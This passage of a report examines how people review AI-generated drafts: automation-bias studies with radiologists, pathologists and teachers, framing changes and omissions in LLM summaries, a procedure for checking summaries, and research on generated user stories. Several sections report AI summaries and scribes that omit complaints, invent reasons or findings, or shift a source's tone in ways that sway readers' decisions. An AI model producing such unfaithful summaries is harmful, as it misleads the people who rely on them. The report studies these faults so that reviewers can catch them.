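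| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Some of these ratings would probably have been wrong without any suggestion, since radiologists have to interpret a mammogram, whereas a reviewer can read the answer directly from an emissions table. The run of ten correct suggestions may have made the radiologists more trusting, but they all saw the same run, so its effect cannot be separated from other influences.

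People may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians had help from a chatbot called PreA during real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at telling these physicians' notes from those of physicians without PreA. The researchers also found no significant differences in how the two groups recorded diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and concluded that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's content.

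This is some reassurance that physicians at work don't copy everything an AI writes, but it doesn't show that they would catch its errors. The comparison did not isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

### Moving part of the way towards a wrong answer

A reviewer can be misled by an AI's answer without fully accepting it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology study in which 28 experts overturned their own correct evaluations in 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with predictions from a working AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds,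 half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. A moderate shift towards the AI's figure can therefore make a correct estimate incorrect. Suppose the true share is 18%, an expert first estimates 20%, and the AI predicts 40%. If the expert moves halfway towards the AI, the new estimate is 30%, which is closer to the true value than the AI's figure but on the wrong side of the threshold.

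Moving about halfway was typical. Rosbach and colleagues measured each expert's reliance on the AI as:

reliance = |assisted estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|assisted estimate − AI prediction| + |assisted estimate − first estimate|)

A score of 0 means the expert kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's prediction. The average was 0.51. Experts moved less when the AI's prediction was worse than their own estimate, but they still moved towards it.

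Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually better than either one. AI assistance did help these experts overall, reducing their average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

The 38 reversals are about 7% of the 560 assisted estimates. The share of wrong AI predictions that experts accepted must be higher, because the AI was on the right side of the threshold for many of those estimates. If it was on the wrong side for five of the 20 images, for example, the experts would have made 140 estimates with wrong advice, and 38 reversals would be 27% of those. Rosbach and colleagues compare their 7% with the 6% to 11% that earlier medical studies reported, but calculating a catch rate requires dividing by the number of wrong predictions.

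There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. In these cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. This difference could easily be chance, because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely, and the researchers did not test it for significance. There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI when hurried. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference.

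A ten-second countdown is also an unusual kind of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally hurry because of the number of cases they have to finish. An analyst with 40 user stories to approve by the end of the day is under the same kind of pressure, but can spend longer on one story and skim the next.

Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, while experts who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. Overall, the experts were more confident with the AI than without it. A reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted judgement is therefore poor evidence that they reached it independently.

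The experiment lacked a comparison group that estimated the images twice without AI. Someone who estimates 24% one day may estimate 27% two weeks later for no particular reason, and that would be enough to cross the threshold. Some of the 38 reversals may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, as may some of the 29 cases in which an expert switched from a wrong evaluation to a correct one.

Experts can also rely on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Rosbach and colleagues also describe the pathologists in their study as reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first assessment.

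### Is the machine to blame, or the wrong information?

In their reply to Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the lower scores may show the effect of wrong information from any source, not a bias towards machines. A physician may also be misled by a wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague. The objection is a good one, because both groups of physicians received their advice from ChatGPT-4o. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, proposes a method that "precisely quantifies automation bias", but to separate the two explanations, the trial would have needed another group that received the same errors from a person.

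The reason reviewers miss errors matters mainly when choosing a remedy. If they defer to machines in particular, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI might help. If any plausible wrong draft misleads them, they need better ways of checking, and an organisation should be just as worried about drafts written by its own staff.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's answer to an exercise, a grade of 5 out of 10, and a list of which of the answer's five parts were correct. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had, a comparison that Qazi and colleagues did not make. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, for which the fair grade was 8, and the others saw an answer with one correct part, for which the fair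 grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grades.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by 3 points.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade attributed to a colleague | Grade attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Grade too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

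When the grade was too harsh, teachers left a larger error in place if they thought the grade came from an AI rather than a colleague. The average remaining error was 0.20 points larger, or about 14%, before adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. After adjustment, it was 0.30 points larger, which is 22% of the average error left when the grade was labelled as a colleague's. The 22% refers to the size of the error, not the number of teachers who failed to correct it.

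The student's work and the suggested grade were identical under both labels, so the difference shows that the AI label had an effect of its own. This effect was small compared with the error that remained under either label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade removed only a little over half of the 3-point error on average, even though they could work out the fair grade by counting the correct parts. With the AI label, they removed a little under half. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem to have identified an important part of the problem, but not all of it.

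No teachers graded the same work without a suggested grade, so it is uncertain how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion. Some teachers may have thought that the parts deserved unequal marks. The result held when Goulas and colleagues moved the fair grade a point in either direction.

When the grade was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. The confidence interval for its adjusted effect runs from about 0.63 points closer to the fair grade to 0.41 points further away, so an effect as large as the one for harsh grades could have gone undetected in either direction. But a separate test found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

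The researchers think teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. This is plausible but less well supported than the main result. Teachers rated the grader's ability after giving their own grades, so the ratings may partly justify decisions they had already made. The paper's account of the ratings is also inconsistent. It reports that teachers considered human graders more able than AI ones whether the grading was harsh or lenient, but its explanation of the harsh case depends on the AI label raising perceived ability.

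The label had a clear effect on harsh grading among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology. It had no clear effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and technology teachers or those less confident with technology. But the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences between them. The study therefore doesn't establish that younger staff make worse reviewers.

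Each teacher graded one exercise for an imaginary student, with an answer key and no workload. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a label changes people's willingness to correct an easily found error. It does not measure how many errors teachers would find in ungraded essays, where they would have to judge the answers themselves. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

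If the asymmetry extends to other decisions, it would matter most where AI drafts recommend refusing or penalising someone. In the invented council, staff might correct less of the error in a benefit payment that was too small if an AI had recommended it than if a colleague had, but show no such difference when the payment was too large. The council's average error could then look acceptable while underpaid claimants bore most of the harm.

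## Reviewing a generated summary

The people who checked emissions figures and exam grades could see the wrong answer and compare it with the evidence. A summary is harder to review because its worst fault may be something it leaves out. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes a headlamp review that complained about a stiff headband and a fiddly charging port and took off two stars. The generated summary describes a bright, versatile lamp that is perfect for camping, and gives a shopper no reason to suspect that the reviewer had any complaints.

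### What the summary can show without its source

A summary can mislead through what it omits, the order and weight it gives to points, its tone, and content it invents. A careful reader can find some of these faults without opening the source.

| Fault | Signs in the summary itself | What only the source can show |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A group or topic the reader expected is missing | Whether anyone raised it, and anything the reader did not expect |
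| Order and weight | One point takes up half the page, or "some" and "several" stand in for numbers | How many people made each point, and how strongly |
| Tone | Loaded words, or praise with no criticism | Whether the source had the same tone |
| Invented content | Contradictions, or claims that conflict with known facts | Plausible details and reasons that have no basis |

How many errors a reader can find in a generated summary depends on what they already know. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. Two of the three reported physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Anyone who knew the consultation was by phone could catch that error.

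*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a generated summary of a health record that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. The increase was real and the stated reason was plausible, so a reviewer could find the error only by checking the record.

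Some slants are hard to see even with the source and the summary both open. Gender differences in summaries of care needs, for example, emerge only when someone compares many summaries.

### How often summaries change the tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* measured changes of tone between a source and its summary, which it calls framing changes. Models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and any difference between the two labels counted as a framing change.

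The rate of about one summary in five came from an early version of the paper, which covered four models. The published version added two newer models, which raised the average to 26.42%.

| Model | Framing changes, reviews | Framing changes, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
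| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* rounds the average to 26.5% and attributes it to reviews alone, but reviews average about 22% and interviews about 30%. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates may not hold for the tools offices use now, though the newer models among the six did not do better.

Some of the changes are probably measurement error. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' own star ratings for 92% of 500 test reviews. If it mislabeled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, its labels would show a change in about 15% of pairs where nothing had changed. The true share of false changes would be lower if its mistakes on a review and on that review's summary overlap, as they probably do.

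A changed label also doesn't always mean that the summary distorted the original. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), the early version of the paper, reprints a long review of a Samsung tablet. The customer likes the apps and the light weight but runs out of storage and returns the tablet. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and its summary negative. The summary may be the fairer description, since the customer returned the tablet.

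The researchers also tested whether summaries favour the beginning of the source. They split each source into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. They counted a summary as biased if the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third. About 10% of summaries met this criterion. The threshold was a rule of thumb, so the rate is useful mainly for comparing models. Gemma, the largest open model, had the highest rate on both kinds of text.

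### Whether the change affects decisions

To test whether changes in framing affect people's choices, the researchers had 70 participants read either original product reviews or generated summaries and say whether they would buy the product. Those who read summaries said yes 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The paper's abstract describes readers of summaries as "32% more likely" to buy, which is roughly the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, they were about 60% more likely. They would also pay 4.5% more for the same product.

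The researchers picked cases in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary, so these figures don't show how much summaries alter decisions on average. In Alessa and colleagues' counts for the first four models, only about 4% of review summaries changed in that direction. Much more often, a positive review became a neutral summary, which would presumably put buyers off. The experiment is still good evidence that a large change of tone can alter a decision when the reader has not seen the source.

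The comparison group read the full review, so the experiment also can't show whether a summary written by a person would have misled participants less. A peer reviewer raised this, and the researchers replied that people could not write summaries at the scale companies use these models. That may be true of a shopping site, but a council with 60 transcripts could ask an analyst to write the summary.

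None of the 18 methods the researchers tried reduced the problems across all models and tasks. One method gave the beginning, middle and end of the source equal space in the summary. With Llama-3-8B on reviews, it brought the summaries closer to the source overall, but the share that favoured the beginning rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Discouraging negative words cut framing changes only from 14.5% to 13.6%, and raised the share that favoured the beginning to 18.4%. When the researchers told the model to be an unbiased summariser and keep the sentiment of the text, framing changes fell slightly on interviews and rose slightly on reviews. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a summary is balanced because the prompt included an instruction to be unbiased.

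### Comparison with human summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, do compare models with people. They collected 15,499 summaries that 27 models wrote of BBC News articles and examined how often each model framed the story, or presented it through a particular interpretation. A summary can frame a story by selecting facts, using evaluative words, or assigning blame. This differs from the San Diego measure because a summary can keep an article's negative tone and still add a new interpretation.

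In one example, the BBC's summary reported a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages in South Africa. The model's version described a "growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". A reader could question the word "scandal" without seeing the article, and might also notice that all meat products contain animals.

Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. Experts labelled 320 of the summaries to check the votes, and considered 77.8% of those the models had called framed to be framed, along with 16.3% of those the models had called unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi corrected every model's rate accordingly:

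framing rate = 0.778 × share voted framed + 0.163 × share voted unframed

On this measure, the BBC's own summaries framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories. Nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, framed political stories more often than the BBC did, and many also framed health and science stories more often. Models given extra training on the BBC's summaries framed stories less often, which suggests that training a model on good examples may help more than telling it to be neutral.

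The comparison has weaknesses. The experts labelled only summaries by models, so the correction may not work for summaries by people. Framed texts were also longer, averaging 147 words against 83, and part of the difference may be because capable models write more. People also framed about half of political stories, so framing is not always an error. A reviewer has to decide whether the interpretation comes from the source and suits the summary's purpose.

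Evidence is mixed on whether people or AI tools write better medical documents. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) compares notes from 11 AI tools and 18 human note takers on five standardised cases, and reports that the AI notes scored consistently lower, especially for thoroughness. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary higher in 25 of 70 cases, and found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those by clinicians.

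### What professionals leave in when they sign off

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians edited the replies as they saw fit before "sending" them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. These were replies rather than summaries, but many reviewers of summaries work the same way, reading one fluent draft after another and changing what looks wrong.

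Reviewers do better when they search for omissions with the source beside them, though less than one might hope. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians complete 75 reviews of generated medical summaries. The clinicians highlighted important content missing from each summary, then edited the summary. Without assistance, they found 50.4% of the omissions and averaged 11.4 minutes per review.

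Disagreement about what matters explains part of the missing half. GPT-5 had decided which sentences counted as important omissions, and even two clinicians who labelled the same documents in full did not agree completely. The two clinicians in *OmitEHR* (2026) also disagreed often when they each judged 250 possible omissions from 25 generated summaries of hospital stays. At least one of them considered 141 of the omissions clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71. Even counting only those 71, 24 of the 25 summaries were missing something meaningful.

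In about half of their reviews, the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study also had software that flagged likely omissions and unsupported statements. Coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the software, but this main result counts every omission that either the software flagged or the clinician highlighted. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose to 60.3%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Flagging an error also did not ensure that clinicians corrected it. An automated check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without the flags, and clinicians edited invented sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had flagged them.

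Human checking removes far more errors from some kinds of draft than from others. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly, which probably helps the reader notice it. The same review suggests that omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

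Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Physicians know roughly what a clinical note should contain, so they may notice a missing allergy. Someone reading a summary of interviews has no similar list to check it against unless they make one.

### A procedure for checking a summary

**Before reading the summary, reviewers should list the points they expect it to cover.** They should base the list on the summary's purpose, including what its reader will have to decide, and on the source, including which groups of people took part. Anchoring makes it harder to think of topics outside the summary after reading it.

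Tests of AI checkers give some support for starting a review by listing the facts in the source. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error and had AI models score them. When the error was an addition or alteration, the checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Rewording the question or taking several votes did not make the checkers usefully better at finding omissions, but having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. One version of this method caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones, while a more cautious version caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so they differ mainly in how readily they flag a note. Even the version that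 caught more missed most of the omissions, and human reviewers may not benefit as much from the method.

The list should also record what counts as important. In *One note in three* (2026), the same researchers had AI models review possible errors in 565 notes from commercial scribes. Changing only the instructions moved the share of possible errors that the models confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Two people who check the same summary without agreed criteria may also reach very different counts.

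The reviewer traces each sentence of the summary to the passage that supports it, then checks who made the claim, how many others agreed and whether any reason the sentence gives appears in the source. This exposes invented content. It also exposes errors of emphasis and tone if the reviewer replaces words like "several" with a count and reads enough around each passage to judge how the speaker felt.

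**Checking the source for omissions.** The reviewer then goes through the source, marks each important passage that the summary covers, and decides whether the unmarked ones belong in it. Reviewers cannot find these omissions by tracing claims, because tracing starts from what the summary already contains. The middle and end of long documents deserve particular attention, given the San Diego results.

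A passing mention should not count as coverage. When a fact appeared in two places and Fox and colleagues removed only the main statement, both of their improved checkers failed. A person can make the same mistake by ticking off "carers" because the word appears somewhere in the summary.

#### Example (invented): the carers' complaint

Four of the council's 60 interviewees apply for benefits on behalf of a relative. All four complained that the portal sends the sign-in code to the relative's phone, so they can't apply unless the relative is with them. The AI's summary omits this complaint. It includes praise from several residents who felt that signing in by phone was secure, and requests from some for clearer wording about documents.

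Before opening the summary, the analyst looks at the interview record sheets and lists the groups whose experience could change the design. One entry reads "people applying for someone else: can they do it alone?"

The analyst then checks each claim against the transcripts. The residents who praised phone sign-in called it quick, and none of them mentioned security, so the security explanation is invented. The analyst replaces "some" with 26, the number of people who wanted clearer wording. The transcripts support every other statement.

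Reading all 60 hour-long transcripts to look for omissions would take more than a week. Instead, the analyst reads the four carers' transcripts in full, along with those of the other small groups on the list, and searches the rest for phrases such as "my mother" and "on behalf of". The complaint about phone sign-in appears in all four carers' transcripts but not in the summary. Other residents praised the feature, so developers who saw only the praise might make it compulsory. The analyst adds a sentence saying that all four carers need a way to apply without their relative's phone.

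Choosing transcripts by group mattered because ten picked at random would have included none of the four carers about 47% of the time.

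## Reviewing generated requirements and user stories

The council's analyst corrected a summary of what residents said, but the user stories specify what developers should build. So the analyst has to check that each story is accurate and decide whether it is worth building and whether any stories are missing. Experiments from before generative AI suggest that the list itself makes these decisions harder. People gave more weight to a wish once someone had labelled it a requirement, and items they had been told to ignore still affected their estimates.

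### Requirements fixation

Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, gave people the same 25 wishes for a health and fitness app under different labels. Some read a list of ideas, such as "The system might measure calorie intake". Others read a list of requirements, with "shall" in place of "might". Everyone then had an hour to sketch the app on paper. Two judges graded the shuffled, anonymous designs from 1 to 5 for originality and practicality.

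The first experiment involved 42 postgraduates in the UK. The second involved 34 in Finland and compared ideas with requirements sorted into five levels of priority.

| Average grade | Labelled as ideas | Labelled as requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Originality, UK | 3.43 | 2.67 |
| Practicality, UK | 2.52 | 3.48 |
| Originality, Finland (with priorities) | 3.06 | 2.06 |
| Practicality, Finland (with priorities) | 1.94 | 3.12 |

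If one design were drawn at random from each British group, the design based on ideas would be more original 66% of the time and less original 16% of the time, going by the published grades. The rest would be ties. The difference between those two shares is an effect size called Cliff's delta, which the paper reports as 0.49. The other three comparisons had effects between 0.41 and 0.46. Because there were so few participants, all four confidence intervals are wide, with lower bounds close to zero.

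Mohanani and colleagues suggest that the cause is "requirements fixation", a tendency to rely heavily on wishes explicitly framed as requirements. Its possible symptoms include failing to question doubtful items or consider unstated needs. A reviewer with those symptoms would approve requirements the AI had guessed and miss needs it had left out.

Their data only partly support this explanation. Participants did consider the list more important when it contained requirements, rating it 4.10 out of 5 rather than 3.14 in the UK, and 3.94 rather than 2.29 in Finland. But these ratings accounted for some of the gain in practicality and very little of the loss in originality, the opposite of what the researchers expected. It is still uncertain how the label changed the designs.

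The participants were also designing an app, and nobody asked them to review the list. We can only infer that an analyst would accept a doubtful user story more readily because it is written as a requirement. This matters for AI drafts because the "As a resident, I want" format has no place to mark uncertainty, so a model's guess looks the same as a need that 26 residents described.

Requirements fixation isn't always harmful. A council may well prefer a practical benefits portal to an original one, and developers should take a sound list of requirements seriously. Mohanani and colleagues recommend keeping the word "requirement" for important needs that are well supported by evidence. A team could follow this advice by calling generated stories "proposals" until someone has traced each one to an interview. Nobody seems to have tested whether that makes reviewers more critical.

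### The obsolete-requirements effect

In a survey of 219 people in industry, cited in *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?* (Gren, Berntsson Svensson and Unterkalmsteiner, 2017), about 85% said they left obsolete requirements in the document, either marked as obsolete or in a separate section. To test whether this affects estimates, Gren and colleagues gave 150 students one of three tasks. One group estimated how many weeks it would take to build four requirements, such as a login with a username and password. A second group estimated five. The third group saw the same five requirements with a note that the fifth should not be implemented, so it had the same work to estimate as the first.

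*Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?* (Gren and Berntsson Svensson, 2021) reports six follow-up experiments on 461 people. The first row of the table combines two of them with the original experiment.

| Average estimate in weeks | Needed requirements only | With extra requirements to build | With the same extras marked "do not build" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 449 Bachelor's students (4 needed, 1 extra) | 4.43 | 5.87 | 9.41 |
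| 60 Master's students (8 needed, 2 extra) | 4.90 | 7.85 | 10.80 |
| 75 practitioners (8 needed, 2 extra) | 4.62 | 6.69 | 8.33 |

Practitioners who saw two extra requirements marked "do not build" estimated 80% more time than those who saw only the eight needed requirements. Those eight later took 3.5 weeks to build. The version of the task people received explained about 54% of the variation in the Bachelor's students' estimates and 53% in the practitioners', a very large effect for a study of human judgement.

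People gave higher estimates when they were told to leave the extra requirements out than when they were told to build them. Anchoring on a longer list could explain why the obsolete items raised the estimates, but not why they raised them above the estimates for building everything. Gren and Berntsson Svensson suggest that obsolete items may also make a project look prone to further changes. They call their explanations speculative and acknowledge that the note may have confused some of the students.

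In the last two experiments, 27 practitioners in five teams estimated their own upcoming work tasks. When the list contained no obsolete requirements, the teams' average estimates were within about 3% of the actual effort. When 9% to 25% of the list was obsolete, they overestimated by 10% to 40%.

The researchers then had a contact at each company mark items as obsolete in the teams' real backlogs, the running lists of work still to do, without the teams' knowledge. The teams planned their work in sprints of two or three weeks. When about a tenth of the backlog was obsolete, they overestimated the next sprint by 22% to 37%. When about a fifth was obsolete, they mostly overestimated by 36% to 63%.

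Gren and Berntsson Svensson suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the overestimate is about twice the percentage of obsolete requirements, but they stress that this is very uncertain. The experiment covered only 15 sprints, and the hours reported for one of them don't match the stated error. One team overestimated by 46% without seeing any obsolete requirements, after deciding to take on 30% more work because earlier sprints had finished early.

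In interviews, nobody on the teams could explain the errors. Three of the five teams had also put obsolete requirements into a sprint by mistake, and one of the three said it had not checked whether they were marked as obsolete. Labelling requirements as obsolete is therefore a weak safeguard even against building them.

Reviewers of AI drafts can create the same problem by marking unwanted stories as "rejected" and leaving them in the list. No experiment seems to have tested this with generated stories, but AI can produce far more stories than a team needs, so the list may contain many rejected ones. Moving them to a separate file before anyone estimates the work takes almost no effort.

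### What generated user stories contain

Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for User Stories in AI Systems*, gave three language models the abstracts of 42 research papers about AI systems, on subjects from health to self-driving vehicles, and asked each model for ten user stories per abstract. They assessed all 1,260 against the 13 criteria of the Quality User Story framework and published the stories as a dataset called UStAI.

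| Share of stories | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Dependent on other stories | 61% | 66% | 54% |
| Overlapping with another story | 22% | 33% | 36% |
| In conflict with another story | 15% | 4% | 4% |
| Touching on an ethical principle | 33% | 15% | 20% |

All the stories were well formed, which in this framework means that each had at least a role and a goal. Each model's stories included between 91 and 113 different roles, such as parents, teachers and patients, even after Yamani and colleagues merged similar ones.

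Some of these people had concerns that the source did not mention. One abstract described sensors that detect aggression in children with ADHD but did not mention privacy. Gemini still wrote a story for a data-privacy advocate who wants assurances that the device will protect the children's data. A generated draft can therefore remind an analyst of someone missing from the source material.

However, some groups appeared in the stories more often than others. In 35% of Llama's stories and 27% of o1-mini's, the role was a researcher, developer, analyst or someone else who was not an end user of the system. Only seven of the 1,260 stories concerned regulators. The most common ethical principles were fairness, transparency and avoiding harm, but many of the ethical stories were too vague to act on.

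Yamani and colleagues checked that the roles in the stories were relevant to each system, but they did not list the roles that should have appeared and count how many were missing. They judged that none of the sets of stories was complete, which they attribute to the short abstracts and the limit of ten stories. A model that works from 60 interview transcripts might do better.

In their results, Gemini's stories conflicted with one another most often, largely because they raised more ethical concerns. For example, the privacy advocate's story conflicts with one about a researcher who wants real-time data on children's aggression. The framework counts this as a defect, but the two people do want incompatible things, and the team has to choose between them or find a compromise. Deleting the advocate's story would improve the score but remove a privacy concern the team needs to consider, so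 the draft with the fewest conflicts may not be the best.

Stories based on real users' comments can also leave people out. *From Reviews to Requirements*, the study that found generated stories readable but repetitive, used reviews of three health apps. Three practitioners gave the best model's stories an average score of 4.53 and agile experts' stories 4.39. The evidence that the generated stories were more repetitive is weaker than it first appears, because it comes from an automated classifier, trained on UStAI for the study, whose uniqueness scores were about 0.30 for the generated stories and 0.33 for the experts'.

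The practitioners judged each user story alongside the app review it came from. They could see whether the story reflected that customer's complaint, but not whether the reviews as a whole represented the people who needed the app. For example, someone who could not sign in may never have written a review.

*Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* measured how well user stories covered a customer's needs, but only the needs the customer already knew about. It repeated an earlier exercise in which 30 students interviewed a person playing the customer for a summer-camp management system. The customer's answers came from a list of 53 user stories the students couldn't see. In the new version, language models played both the analysts and the customer. The best models' stories matched 96% of the list, compared with 53% for the students' stories.

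These models were good at getting information from a simulated customer who already had it. If the 53 stories had omitted parents who speak little English, a draft could have matched all 53 and still omitted those parents. According to the study, its reference list covers only part of what a system might need.

Asking the same model for a second draft may not help much, because gaps in the first draft could easily recur. On average, more than half the stories in one run of Claude 3 Sonnet had a close match in another run, compared with under 2% for any two students. Part of this difference comes from wording, because the measure compares how similar the texts are.

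Existing software is an even narrower source. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) reports that a model invented few requirements when working from code. Human evaluators flagged 24.5% of the results for wording that often signals a quality problem but is not necessarily a defect. The model also could not reliably write requirements that the code did not already meet, even when the prompt asked for them. A council that generated user stories from its old portal's code would probably get a good description of what the portal does for people who can already use it, but miss what other people need.

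### How people judge generated requirements

People often prefer generated requirements to those written by a person. Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, had 50 people describe a piece of software they wanted. GPT-4 wrote requirements for each description from a single prompt, and a freelance expert wrote their own version in an hour. Each participant then scored both documents from 1 to 10 for how well they matched the idea, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's documents scored 1.12 points higher on average. Participants saw no significant difference in completeness.

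The experts were at a disadvantage because they could not ask questions, which is much of a requirements analyst's job. The AI's version was also always labelled "Document 01", so its position may have affected the scores. The result is good evidence that a model can turn a written brief into a plausible first draft, but weaker evidence that it can replace an analyst who talks to the customer.

Participants tended to credit the better-matched documents to human experts. Documents they believed a person had written averaged 8.52, while those they attributed to AI averaged 7.38. But they were poor at telling the two apart. About 60% recognised the AI's document, and 42% recognised the expert's. An analyst who expects to recognise AI work by its faults may therefore be least suspicious of the generated drafts that fit the brief best.

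Checking whether a document fits the brief is also a limited test. Hymel and Johnson asked people to compare the documents with their own ideas, as a project sponsor would. If the sponsor has not thought of residents without smartphones, a document that omits those residents can still score 10.

People may be better able to check requirements that describe their own needs. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, asked 26 students and professionals to write five user stories each for a new integrated development environment, a program for writing code. GPT-4o rewrote the stories, and participants compared the new versions with their originals. They generally found the revisions easier to read and closer to what they had meant. In 43% of cases, they said the revision had added something important they had not mentioned.

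Some of these additions may have been needs that people had forgotten to state, and others may have been plausible suggestions that people adopted as their own after reading them. The study could not separate the two.

Participants reported factual or logical errors in seven of the 130 revisions. The ten more experienced participants reported errors in six of their 50 revisions, and the other 16 in one of their 80. Mircea and colleagues think the experienced participants were more alert to inaccuracies. That is likely, but nobody checked the revisions independently, so the less experienced participants may have missed errors or may have had fewer to find. Both groups judged one story at a time, and only for themselves. The researchers did not ask them whether the stories as a whole would serve other users.

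Requirements engineers were more critical in *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025). The study used 58 Spotify app reviews from users who had found something confusing. For each review, eight engineers chose between a requirement written by ChatGPT 3.5 and one written by engineers at their own company, without knowing which was which. They generally preferred the human version, especially for its relevance and correctness.

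ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and the engineers may have favoured their colleagues' way of writing. Like Hymel and Johnson's participants, they also had a second version to compare with the first, which most office reviewers lack. Differences between two versions give a reviewer a reason to go back to the source that a single fluent draft does not.

### Why good form can pass for good coverage

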